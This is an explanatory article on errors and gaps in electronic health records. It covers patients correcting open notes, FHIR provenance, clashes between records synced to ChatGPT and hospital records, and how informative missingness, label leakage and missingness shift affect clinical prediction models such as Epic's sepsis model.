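Advocates of open records argue that access improves quality because patients catch mistakes that clinicians miss. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who found an invented claim about drug use in a medical letter, which hardly anyone else could have known was false.

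The best-known evidence for the argument is a survey by Bell and colleagues, who in 2017 invited 136,815 patients at three American health systems to take part. Of those who replied, 22,889 had read at least one visit note in the past year and answered the questions about errors. Among these readers, 4,830 (21.1%) had found what they considered a mistake, not counting misspellings. Of those 4,830, 32.4% called the worst mistake somewhat serious and 9.9% called it very serious, so about 9% of all the readers had found a mistake they considered at least somewhat serious.

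Some of these mistakes could have had serious consequences. One patient was advised to end a pregnancy because the gestational sac was said to measure 25 mm and no embryo was visible. The patient checked the ultrasound report, which gave the size as 2.5 mm. Another patient carried a BRCA1 mutation, which greatly raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer, but was recorded as not having it. The clinician corrected the note at once. The very serious mistakes most often involved diagnoses (27.5%), medical history (23.9%), and medicines or allergies (14.0%). In 6.5% of cases, the patient had read information about someone else.

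The survey's 21.1% is a percentage of readers, not notes, so it is not comparable with the error rates for AI drafts. Only 21.7% of invited patients replied, those with complaints may have been more likely to reply, and nobody checked their claims. Some of the reported mistakes may be disagreements between patient and doctor, a problem that *Assessment of Patients’ Ability to Review Electronic Health Record Information* also raises.

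Later surveys support the general finding, but their rates vary widely. In that smaller study, 12.4% of 210 patients had found errors. *Patients' Willingness and Ability to Identify and Respond to Errors* reports 17.8% of 445. *Experiences from patients in mental healthcare accessing their electronic health records*, which surveyed 6,157 people in four European countries, reports the highest rate. Almost 48% had found errors, with national rates ranging from 21% in Estonia to 51% in Sweden. Mental health notes contain more of the clinician's interpretation than laboratory reports do, so patients have more to dispute.

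Patients who find mistakes in their notes are unrepresentative of everyone whose notes contain them. In Bell's survey, 25.6% of readers with a master's or doctoral degree reported a mistake, compared with 12.0% of those with a high school education or less. Readers who spoke a language other than English or Spanish at home were 40% less likely than English speakers to report a serious mistake. It seems unlikely that their notes were so much better, and some of these patients probably need the interpreters whose errors the scribes copied. People in poor health reported serious mistakes more often, as did those who had read at least four notes, which makes sense because they had more text to check.

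### From noticing a mistake to correcting it

Patients can catch errors only in notes they open. The paper *The 21st Century Cures Act* describes an American academic hospital where clinicians shared 42,561 inpatient notes with patients in October 2021, and patients viewed 2,613 of them, or about 6%. The share could well be higher for clinic visits, because hospitalized patients may be occupied with other things.

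Many patients who find an error in their records take no action, according to surveys cited in *Patient Use of a Comment Function in Electronic Health Records* (Hagström, Kharko and Hägglund, 2026). The paper examines a Swedish attempt to make reporting easier. Starting in 2015, patients could attach comments to their notes, and in the Uppsala region they could share these comments with clinicians. In total, 659 patients left 1,655 meaningful comments, of which 590 (35.7%) concerned errors, missing information or disagreements with the record. One patient wrote that the note listed an injury to the right foot when the injury was to the left. Patients had to switch the function on again at every login, and clinicians were not required to read the comments. Sweden removed the function at the end of 2021 after the technology behind it became obsolete, and has not brought it back.

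Good figures on how often hospitals accept corrections are hard to find. *Patients, clinicians and open notes* reports that 85% of patients who contacted their physician about an error were satisfied with the outcome, but the count it gives, 231 of 331, is 70%. Satisfaction also doesn't measure how often corrections are accepted, because a patient can be satisfied with an explanation that leaves the record unchanged.

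Correcting a record also takes effort from the hospital. Staff interviewed for *Provider and information technology operations staff perspectives* said that a clinician must approve any change to medical data, and that some identifying details, such as a date of birth, need further checks. This protects the record from patients' mistakes but adds work for already busy staff. American privacy rules give providers 60 days to make or refuse the change, as TechTarget notes, and an app could copy the wrong entry many times in that period.

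In Britain, a wrong entry generally stays in the record even after everyone agrees it is wrong. Quint and Brownrigg defend this practice, comparing it to crossing out a line in a paper record and signing the change. The old entry is worth keeping because it explains why somebody once prescribed a drug. Clinicians can add a code to show that a disease has resolved, but a program that reads only the original diagnosis code will treat the patient as ill.

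Access to notes evidently helps individual patients, and hospitals should listen to patients who can spot a tenfold error. But it is a weak general check on data quality, because correcting most errors depends on a patient reading the right note, recognising the mistake, reporting it and reaching someone willing to change it. Educated patients probably also benefit more, so their records may end up more accurate than other people's.

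### Provenance and how it gets lost

When two entries conflict, it helps to know where each came from. FHIR has a separate type of resource for this, called Provenance, which can record:

- the entry it describes, known as the target
- when someone created or changed the entry, and when the system recorded this
- the people, organisations or devices responsible, and on whose behalf they acted
- what they did, such as creating or updating the entry
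- any earlier source, and whether the new entry revises, quotes or derives from it

The first Provenance resource for a blood thinner might name the prescribing doctor and the date. If a nurse later changed the status to "stopped", a second resource would name the nurse and point to the earlier version. However, FHIR R4, the version that certified American systems must support, requires only the target, the time of recording and at least one responsible party, so a hospital can meet the standard by naming itself and leaving out the history.

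There is little published evidence on how often hospitals fill in the rest. Work by Boyce and colleagues suggests that even the source of a record can be hard to establish. They used server addresses and other metadata to trace where patients' records had come from. They identified the health system for 98 links between a participant and a system, but another 26, about one in five of the total, led only to a general address at a software vendor or to a customer they couldn't identify.

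Provenance can be lost at several points before a record reaches a chatbot. The Provenance resource is separate from the prescription, so an app may download the prescription without requesting its history. If a company that combines records gives the prescription a new identifier, the Provenance resource still points to the old one unless the company updates the link. When the company finds the same drug in two hospitals' files, it may merge the entries and keep only one history. A language model may then summarise the result as "takes a blood thinner", which omits both the hospital and the date.

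Boyce and colleagues avoid some of this by keeping both copies of a duplicate and labelling each as coming from a structured document or a FHIR resource. This makes the record longer and more repetitive. The label also doesn't identify who first made the statement. Even complete provenance, which would correctly name the clinician who signed the note, would not reveal that a physical examination recorded in it was invented.

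### One medicine, two versions

Suppose the woman with the sore knee tells ChatGPT that she no longer takes the blood thinner. This changes her Health profile but not the hospital's record. Four months later her doctor phones and tells her to restart the tablets, and she still has enough at home.

| | Hospital record | ChatGPT profile | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribes the drug | Active | Active | Blood thinner |
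| Doctor stops it by phone | Active | Active | No blood thinner |
| She corrects ChatGPT | Active | Not current | No blood thinner |
| Doctor restarts it by phone | Active | Not current | Blood thinner |

The hospital's entry is now right by accident, while the profile she corrected is out of date. If she asks about ibuprofen again, ChatGPT could rely on the profile and miss the risk of bleeding, which is worse than the needless warning she got before. A new prescription would have given the hospital something to send to the app, but the phone call did not. OpenAI's help page does not explain which source ChatGPT uses when the profile and the hospital's data conflict.

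ChatGPT's memory may hold a third version. When memory is on, ChatGPT can save facts from a health conversation for later chats, so it might keep her remark about stopping the drug. If she disconnected the hospital, OpenAI would delete the synced data from its systems within 30 days, but anything already in her conversations would stay until she deleted it.

She would do best to correct both records and ask the clinic to change the prescription's status whenever she stops or restarts the drug. Software could help by storing her correction, with its date and her name as the source, next to the hospital's dated entry. It could then detect that the two disagree and that her correction is four months old, and display a question about whether she is taking the blood thinner now.

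## How a prediction model learns from gaps in records

A developer who trains a prediction model on half a million records can't ask every patient what is missing. The model estimates the chance of an outcome, such as kidney injury or death, from patterns in past records. For each patient in the training data, the developer supplies a label recording whether the outcome occurred. The model learns whatever patterns go along with that label, including gaps in the records. If most patients without a kidney test turned out to have healthy kidneys, the model will predict a lower risk of kidney problems when the test is missing.

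This inference is often sensible in the hospital that supplied the training data, but it can fail badly when a test is missing from the record for some other reason, for instance because the patient's app could not download it.

### Why a value is missing

Statisticians sort missing data using categories that go back to a 1976 paper by Donald Rubin. Gao, Albu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records*, give a hospital example of each:

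- Missing completely at random: the chance of a gap has nothing to do with the patient. A piece of equipment fails and nobody gets a reading.
- Missing at random: the chance of a gap depends only on facts that the record does contain. Staff record the Glasgow Coma Scale, a score of consciousness, more often in intensive care than on other wards, and the record shows which ward the patient was on.
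- Missing not at random: the chance of a gap depends on something the record lacks, often the missing value itself. A patient in severe pain may decline to rate it, so the worst scores are the likeliest to be absent.

"Missing at random" is a misleading term, because such gaps can follow a strict pattern. It means that among patients who look alike in the recorded data, those with a value and those without one don't differ systematically in what the value would be. When this holds, a statistician can estimate a missing coma score from similar patients on the same ward. This method would underestimate the missing pain scores, because the patients who answered were in less pain.

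It can be hard to tell which category applies, because calculations on the recorded data alone can't show whether a doctor had an unrecorded reason for ordering a test. Suppose a doctor orders a kidney test for a patient with low blood pressure. If the blood pressure is in the record and was the doctor's only reason, the results of untested patients are missing at random. If the doctor also ordered the test because the patient looked grey, and didn't write that down, those results are missing not at random.

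### What a test order reveals

A gap in a patient's record is called informative missingness when the gap is itself evidence about the patient. In the best-known demonstration, *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied all 669,452 eligible patients treated at two Boston hospitals in the year from July 2005. They tried to predict which patients the records would show as alive three years later.

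Researchers first examined whether patients had had each of 272 laboratory tests, regardless of the results. After allowing for age, sex and race, they found a significant link between having the test and survival for 233 of the tests (86%). Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these, and more likely to survive for the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others ordered at routine check-ups. A missing result can therefore be linked to better or worse survival, depending on the test.

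The time of the test also predicted survival. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived three years. Patients tested at 4 pm did better even when their count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Doctors seldom take blood in the middle of the night unless they are worried about the patient. Among the 174 tests where either the timing or the result improved on a prediction from age, sex and race, timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 (68%).

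Doctors would still need to read the test results. Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models that looked at one type of test at a time, and for most tests the best prediction came from combining timing and result. The time of an order is useful because it reflects a doctor's bedside judgement, so it would lose much of its value in a hospital that tested everybody at 4 am.

Sick patients get more tests, so they have fuller records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Those with life-threatening disease had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients. A researcher who keeps only patients with plenty of data will therefore get an unusually sick group.

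Gaps also carry information in newer studies, but the gain from using it can be small. Gao and colleagues predicted bloodstream infections in 30,862 episodes of catheter use at a Belgian hospital. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition than to one who does not. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect model. Adding inputs that marked which values were missing gave an AUROC of up to 0.782, compared with 0.776 when the researchers only filled each gap with a typical value. They warn that the advantage may not last, because patterns of missing data change over time.

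In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers*, Weavil, Rigdon and Lotspeich (2026) predicted hospital admissions using an index that counts unhealthy values across ten measures of bodily stress. Doctors order some of these measures only when they see a need, and the traditional index counts a missing value as healthy. Fitting a separate model to each combination of missing measures seemed to predict admissions better, but the improvement disappeared when they tested the models on patients whose data had not been used to fit them. The study had 707 patients and 16 combinations, one of which contained a single patient, so there was little data to learn from in the rarer groups.

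### A sepsis model that relied on doctors' suspicions

A model that learns from doctors' decisions may give them little new information. The standard example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Its inputs included antibiotics, which patients usually get because a doctor already suspects an infection.

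In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues checked how well the model did without this help. They used 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 to 2020 and tried three cut-offs, counting only the model's scores up to each one. The strictest was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis).

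| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of stays, so an alert before treatment was about as likely to be correct as picking a patient at random. Researchers call this problem label leakage, because the model's inputs contain information about the answer. A hospital that looked only at the AUROC of 0.87 would have wrongly concluded that the model could warn of sepsis early.

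Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Any model has less data early in a stay, and the typical sepsis patient had 22 orders on file when treatment began, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used no orders from clinicians. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, but less than that of Epic's model.

The figure of 0.47 comes from one hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests of the same model with results from 0.47 to 0.83, and *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled figure of 0.65.

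Epic released a rebuilt version of its sepsis model in 2022, which performs much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, after each system had tuned the model on its own past data. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had shown any sign of suspecting sepsis. False alarms remain common, since at a setting that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

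Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied Kamran's method to the new version at a Massachusetts hospital group. With the sepsis definition the group had used to train the model, the AUROC was 0.89 and did not drop when they excluded scores from after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic. It fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. The model may still benefit from doctors' suspicions at that point, although Wong and colleagues saw a drop of at most 0.02 with that cutoff. The new version seems to have fixed most of the leakage, but as of August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

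Epic advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. In the newer evaluation, Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. This removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, so the good results do not cover some of the patients with the least data.

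### When half the kidney tests go missing

The sepsis models ran on the hospital's own records, but a model trained on a hospital's own records may do worse on records that patients have downloaded.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 76 of whom have a kidney injury. Doctors test the 200 patients they are worried about, and 60 of them have the injury. Of the 800 untested patients, 16 have the injury, but it is discovered only later. For simplicity, assume the test is always right.

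A model trained on these records correctly learns that a positive result means kidney injury and that a missing result means a 2% risk, because 16 of the 800 untested patients had the injury. By flagging the positive results, the model finds 60 of the 76 cases.

The hospital's developers then put the model into an app that reads patient-held records, and half of the test results fail to arrive, purely at random. The patients are the same, and their kidney health is unchanged.

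| | Hospital's records | Patient-held records |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a result | 200 | 100 |
| Injuries among them | 60 | 30 |
| Patients with no result | 800 | 900 |
| Injuries among them | 16 | 46 |
| True risk with no result | 2% | 5.1% |
| Risk the model assigns with no result | 2% | 2% |
| Cases found | 60 of 76 | 30 of 76 |

The group with no result now contains the 800 patients whom nobody tested and 100 whose result got lost. Of those 100, 30 have the injury, so the risk for patients with a lost result is 30%, which is 15 times what the model assigns them. A doctor was worried enough to order the test for all 100, but the app cannot distinguish them from the 800 who were never tested. The model's error rate for patients with a result is as low as before, so a developer who checked only those patients would not notice the problem.

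Missingness shift occurs when the values that are missing, or the reasons they are missing, change between a model's training and its use. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) introduced the term and describes an American healthcare provider that had a COVID-19 vaccination on file for only 40.5% of 121,329 adults. Public data put the true share in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had presumably been vaccinated elsewhere, such as at a pharmacy or a stadium. If the provider had added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would have risen quickly without any change in patients' health.

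### When missingness shift can be corrected

In the mildest case, the model can see which values are missing. Zhou and colleagues prove that if gaps occur at random, or depend only on facts that every record contains, then patients with the same data and the same gaps have the same risk in both settings. The relationship the model learned therefore still holds, although developers may have to reweight the training data if the model was too simple to capture it fully. The kidney example does not meet this condition, because the doctors' worry determined who got tested and the record doesn't contain it. That is why "no result" can mean a 2% risk in one place and 5.1% in another.

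Adjusting for gaps is harder when a blank looks the same as a "no", as with the vaccinations. Zhou and colleagues show how badly a model can perform if developers make no adjustment. Suppose two fields contain identical information, and the training hospital nearly always fills in the second while the new hospital nearly always fills in the first. A linear model (one that adds up weighted inputs) will rely almost entirely on the second field. That field is usually empty at the new hospital, so the model will do no better there than guessing the average for everybody. In another of their examples, there is no limit to how much worse than that a model can do.

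They also offer a correction, which does not require knowing who is ill in the new setting:

1. Count how often each value appears in the training data and in the new data.
2. Calculate the extra loss as 1 − (share recorded in the new data ÷ share recorded in the training data). For the kidney test this is 1 − (10% ÷ 20%), or 50%.
3. Delete that share of the values from the training data at random.
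4. Train the model again on the thinned data.

In the kidney example, the retrained model would learn to predict a 5.1% risk for patients with no result, which is right on average. Zhou and colleagues assume in their proofs that the gaps in both settings are random, and the hospital's original gaps were not random. But the extra results were lost at random, and in this example that is enough for the deletion to work.

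The correction does not recover the lost results. The model now gives an accurate risk for a group of 900 people, but finding the 46 injuries among them would still require testing all 900. Sending the test orders to the app would help much more, because it could then pick out the 100 patients with an order but no result, and repeating those 100 tests would find 30 of the missing cases.

Developers can delete values but cannot restore them, so the method works properly only if every field in the new data is missing at least as often as in the training data. For linear models, Zhou and colleagues derive a formula that works whether the new data have more or fewer gaps. Developers also cannot tell from the data how much is missing in total. If a quarter of patients have a diagnosis on file, then perhaps a quarter have the disease and every case is recorded, or half have it and half of the cases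 are missing. The method requires only the difference in missingness between the two settings, but that difference is meaningful only if the patients are otherwise alike.

In simulations that met the assumptions, the corrections usually improved linear models, sometimes substantially. With the two duplicate fields, a linear model's average error fell from 1.26 to 0.19, on a scale where guessing the average gives an error of 1. A more flexible model with no correction did slightly better than the corrected linear model, because it could use whichever field was filled in.

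The corrections failed on real data. Zhou and colleagues tried to predict deaths within 48 hours from the intensive care records of two hospitals, training on one hospital and testing on the other. In both directions, the unadjusted model had a higher AUROC than either corrected model, though its scores were also poor, at 0.59 and 0.58. The two hospitals probably had different kinds of patients, and doctors may have skipped tests because of how a patient was doing. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that both would violate their assumptions.

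Downloaded records probably violate these assumptions too, because their data is not lost at random and the All of Us comparison suggests that people who download their records differ from other patients. *Domain Adaptation Under MNAR Missingness* (Stokes, Do and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of correction to data missing not at random, but only under further assumptions. A developer would need to know a lot about why results are missing before choosing between such methods.

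### False labels

So far the labels have been correct, since all 76 kidney injuries were eventually discovered. In practice, developers usually take the label from the same incomplete record as the rest of the training data. If a patient develops a kidney injury and is treated at another hospital, the first hospital's record shows no injury, so the patient is labeled healthy in the training data.

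Suppose this happens to 8 of the 16 untested patients. The model then learns that a missing test result means a 1% risk instead of 2%. Its measured performance also improves, because the hospital has recorded only 68 of the 76 injuries. The model appears to find 60 of 68 (88%) when it really finds 60 of 76 (79%). Missing labels are harder to notice than missing inputs because they can make a model look better, whereas missing inputs usually make it look worse.

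The developers of Epic's first sepsis model defined the start of sepsis as the moment when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Any case that doctors missed would therefore have counted as no sepsis, even though a warning would be most valuable for those patients.

A more formal definition helps, but it still depends on what doctors do. The one Wong and colleagues used requires a culture and antibiotics as evidence of a suspected infection. The new model's alerts were live at their four health systems, so an alert could have prompted the orders that then confirmed it. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by hiding the scores from clinicians. The timing of the label may also be wrong. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*,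 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and, on average, recommended starting antibiotics 7 hours before the onset of sepsis under the standard definition.

A health record may even omit a patient's death, so a patient who died at home may look the same as one who stopped coming to appointments. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* (2019) compared a database of lung cancer patients with a more reliable source of death dates. The database overstated median survival by about half a month for one group of patients. When the researchers simulated a database that captured only 63.4% of deaths, the error grew to 3.3 months, which is a long time in advanced lung cancer.

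### Patients with less access to care

Gaps and false labels can make a model less accurate for some patients than for others, because people who can't afford a doctor, or who use several clinics that don't share files, tend to have thinner records. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Emily Getzen and Qi Long describe their 2023 study of this problem. They couldn't know what was missing from real records, so they removed data themselves to imitate different levels of access to care. They removed related entries together, since a record that lacks a diabetes diagnosis will probably lack the insulin too. The missing data harmed predictions more for Black patients than for white patients, including predictions of diabetes and high blood pressure. Because the gaps were simulated, the size of the effect depends on how realistic they were.

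Zink, Luan and Chen measured real gaps in records in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance* (2024; published in *Nature Health* in 2026 as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*). They studied 134,513 participants in All of Us who had answered questions about their health and about whether they had put off care or struggled to pay for it. For 29 of 37 conditions, diagnoses that participants reported were missing from the record more often for those who had trouble getting care. Among people who reported high blood pressure, the record lacked the diagnosis for 47% of those with poorer access and 41% of the others. For depression, the figures were 64% and 60%.

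The differences between the groups are modest, and the amount missing for everyone may be more striking. But Zink and colleagues treated participants' own reports as the truth, and some people will have reported conditions that no doctor had diagnosed.

They then trained a model to predict who would get a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within two years. At the same cut-off score, it identified 66.4% of new cases among people with good access, 58.2% among those who had trouble paying and 57.0% among those who had delayed care. The AUROC did not differ significantly between the groups, which suggests that the model ranked people about equally well within each group but gave lower scores to those with poorer access. With the participants' own reports added, the model identified 69.4% of cases among people who had trouble paying, so missing information seems to have caused much of the gap.

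These percentages are less precise than they look. Only 0.6% of the 52,046 people in this part of the study developed diabetes, or about 300 across all the groups, so a gap of nine points probably reflects about a dozen patients. The labels are also uncertain. Someone who avoids doctors because of the cost can have diabetes for years without a diagnosis, and the study would count the model as right for predicting that they were healthy, so the true gap could well be larger.

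Models don't always do worse for disadvantaged groups. In Dutta and colleagues' evaluation, the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients, and it did slightly better for Hispanic patients than for others. But everyone in that study had reached a hospital, where staff take frequent measurements, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model works for people whose main problem is getting to one.

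El Mir, de Sousa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Moving beyond the empty cell* that researchers are wrong to treat gaps in records as mainly a statistical problem. In their view, health data are essentially never missing at random, because social conditions determine who gets measured. In intensive care, for example, a nurse may skip an overnight blood sugar check on a patient who speaks little English, because explaining it would mean finding an interpreter. They cite a study of almost 25,000 intensive care patients in which English speakers had their blood sugar measured 8% more often than other patients. In the same study, Black and Hispanic patients were checked more often than white patients with similar illnesses, so disadvantage does not always mean fewer data. A model could wrongly treat those extra checks as a sign of more severe illness.

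The claim that health data are never missing at random goes too far, since analysers break down and files get lost. Rubin's categories can accommodate social causes too, and a statistician who knows about the interpreters can use that knowledge. But El Mir and colleagues are right that the cause of a gap affects how to fix it. An interpreter on the night shift could prevent a missing blood sugar measurement, which no calculation can recover afterwards.

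Some patients leave hospital before staff can record much about them. El Mir and colleagues report that Indigenous Australians are almost four times as likely as other Australians to discharge themselves from intensive care against medical advice. Patients who do this have a death rate about 46% higher over the next eight years. The hospital's data on them stop when they leave, and a model trained on the patients who stayed will tend to underestimate how ill the patients who left are.

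## What a system can do when a value is missing

When a value is missing, the software can estimate it, use the fact that it is missing as evidence, search the rest of the record, ask the patient, or decline to make a decision. The best option depends on why the value is missing, which the software often cannot determine.

### The best possible prediction

Statisticians write the target as E[Y | X_obs, M], the expected value of the outcome Y given the recorded values X_obs and M, a list of ones and zeros that shows which values are missing. If Y is 1 for patients with a kidney injury and 0 for everyone else, this expected value is the probability of an injury. No other prediction from the same incomplete record has a smaller average squared error, as Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues explain in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021).

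In *Prediction with Missing Data*, Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) contrast this target with one that leaves out M. Their example is an emergency patient who may have a severe brain injury. Staff want to know whether she takes a blood thinner, but a badly injured patient may be unable to tell them. A missing answer is therefore evidence of a brain injury, and a prediction that ignores M doesn't use that evidence.

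In the kidney example, a patient with no test result had a 2% risk at the hospital and a 5.1% risk in the app that lost half the results. A prediction that ignored M would give that patient the average risk for everyone, 7.6%, in both places. This is too high in both, but it doesn't change with the number of results lost. Catoire and colleagues see a trade-off between using the information in missing values and avoiding the danger of missingness shift, and they want developers to choose a target before building the model.

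### Filling the gap with an estimate

Imputation replaces a missing value with an estimate based on the values that are present. Single imputation uses one estimate. The crudest method inserts the median from the training data, and another carries forward the patient's last result. Regression imputation predicts the missing value from the patient's other values, using a formula the developer derived from patients who had the measurement. All of these methods can run instantly on a single patient if the developer supplies the medians or formulas with the model.

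The model then treats a guess as a measurement, which can make its prediction badly wrong. Suppose the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm is 20% at a potassium level of 2.5 or 6.5 millimoles per litre and 1% at 4.5 (the figures are invented). A patient's other results suggest that her level is either 2.5 or 6.5, with equal chances. The software fills in the average, 4.5, and reports a risk of 1% when the true risk is 20%. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that even the best estimate of a missing value, fed into a perfect model for complete records, generally gives a worse prediction than the best possible one. The error is small if the missing value is easy to guess or if the risk changes with that value in roughly a straight line.

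Multiple imputation avoids this mistake by working with several guesses:

1. The software draws a plausible value at random from the range that the patient's other data suggest.
2. It repeats the draw, perhaps ten times, to produce ten completed records.
3. It makes a prediction from each completed record.
4. It averages the predictions.

About half the draws for the potassium patient would be very low and half very high. Each would give a risk of 20%, so the average risk would be right.

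Medical researchers widely recommend multiple imputation, but mainly for estimating effects across many patients. A researcher studying how strongly kidney function affects survival needs an unbiased estimate of that effect. She also knows who died, and she should use this when filling in missing kidney results, because the patients who died are more likely to have had bad ones. Software at the bedside needs a good prediction for one patient whose outcome nobody knows yet, so it can't use the outcome to fill in missing values. Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, add that many of the ways around this problem require the original training data or a lot of computing power in the clinic. Gao and colleagues, who compared methods on catheter infections in Belgium, also cite a 2020 paper by Sperrin and colleagues for the point that unbiased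 estimates of a model's coefficients do not guarantee better predictions.

Tsvetanova and colleagues simulated 600 scenarios, each with 100,000 patients for developing a model and another 100,000 for testing it. For models that will always require clinicians to enter every value, the researchers recommend filling gaps in the development and test data by multiple imputation that includes the outcome. If values may be missing when the model is used, they recommend filling gaps by the same method at every stage. Mixing methods mostly harmed calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. When the chance of a gap depended on both the missing value and the outcome, no method gave an unbiased estimate of how well the model would perform on complete records.

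Developers often don't say how their models should handle missing values. Gao and colleagues describe a review of 16 models for predicting catheter infections. For 11 of them, the developers had not reported how they dealt with missing data, and none discussed what to do when a single new patient has a missing value.

Le Morvan and colleagues prove that with unlimited training data and a flexible enough model, almost any way of filling gaps leads to the best possible prediction, whatever the reason for the gaps. For example, if every missing potassium level is filled in as 4.137, the model can learn what happens to patients with exactly that level, and the number works as a code for "missing". The choice of method still matters in practice because real datasets are limited and a model needs many examples to learn such an abrupt exception. Even so, the theorem suggests that developers should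 not spend too much effort on perfect guesses, and *Imputation for prediction* (2024) likewise warns of diminishing returns.

### Using the gap as evidence

A missing-value indicator explicitly marks whether a value is missing. For a potassium level, the developer adds an input that is 1 when the level is missing and 0 when it is present, and puts a fixed number in the empty field. The model then learns how much a missing potassium level should raise or lower its risk estimate.

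Gao and colleagues compared missing-value indicators with the main kinds of imputation. Each day, their models used 21 inputs to predict the chance of a bloodstream infection within the next seven days. Infections occurred in 970 catheter episodes (3.1%). The researchers split the data at random 100 times, training on two-thirds of the admissions and testing on the rest. Regression imputation did worst on most days, with an AUROC of 0.768 at best. Indicators did slightly better than filling gaps with typical values, and combining them with more elaborate imputation raised the AUROC only from 0.782 to 0.783. Including the outcome in multiple imputation made no clear difference, perhaps because the inputs predicted infection poorly.

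Indicators were also the fastest method, so they were a sensible choice at that hospital. However, all the data came from 2012 and 2013, and random splits of the same two years can't reveal missingness shift. One input concerned the drug ciclosporin, which the hospital rarely ordered after 2017. The meaning of an indicator for it would have changed, because the value went from missing for some patients to missing for nearly all. Gao and colleagues also imagine a hospital that starts requiring nurses to tick a box after each routine check. A missing check would then no longer suggest that the patient was well.

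The kidney example shows how far apart the methods can be. For a patient with no test result, they give the following risks:

| Method | Risk of kidney injury |
|---|---|
| Fill in the most common result, which is negative | 0% |
| Use an indicator trained on the hospital's records | 2% |
| Ignore the gap and use the average for all patients | 7.6% |
| Impute the result from patients who had the test | 30% |

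The indicator gives the right risk for patients whom nobody tested. Imputation overstates their risk 15-fold, because doctors tested the patients they were worried about. But for patients whose results got lost on the way to the app, imputation is exactly right and the indicator's estimate is far too low. A record of the test order would show whether a missing result was lost or the patient was never tested.

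Statisticians still disagree about using missing-value indicators. Mertens (2025), in *Prediction in the presence of missing values*, argues that imputation has no credible alternative. Statistics Views' *Layman's abstract for paper on handling missing predictor values* summarises a study of Dutch patients with implanted defibrillators, in which imputation also did best overall. It adds that imputation lets users see what the software has assumed about a patient. For example, a doctor can more easily object to an assumed potassium level of 4.1 than to the effect of an indicator.

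### A separate model for each pattern of gaps

The developer can also train one model on patients with complete records, another on those who lack only a potassium level, and so on. Each new patient gets the model that matches the gaps in her record. This approach needs no imputation, and with enough data it works whatever the reason for the gaps. But 10 inputs can be present or missing in 1,024 combinations, and 20 inputs in more than a million, so many combinations may have too few patients to train a model.

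Catoire and colleagues tried this on 678 trauma patients in Bordeaux, 147 of whom had severe injuries. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so a lower score is better. The table leaves out the three rarest patterns.

| What was missing | Patients | Separate models | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
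| Nothing | 424 | 0.129 | 0.229 |
| Oxygen status | 93 | 0.227 | 0.242 |
| Clotting disorder | 78 | 0.178 | 0.207 |
| Mental state | 45 | 0.252 | 0.240 |
| Oxygen status and clotting disorder | 15 | 0.343 | 0.236 |
| All patients | 678 | 0.165 | 0.228 |

Separate models did best for complete records and badly for the 15 patients with two gaps, because that group was too small to learn much from. Neither method did well overall. Predicting the average risk of 21.7% for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.170. The separate models did only slightly better than that, and multiple imputation did worse. The imputation models probably had some problem other than the gaps, so their poor score is weak evidence against imputation in general.

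It is easy to misjudge what a missing value means. In the same data, 48 of the 121 patients without an oxygen status (40%) had severe injuries, compared with 99 of the other 557 (18%). Catoire and colleagues suggest that staff may not measure oxygen when a patient looks stable, but perhaps staff were too busy treating the worst cases to write it down.

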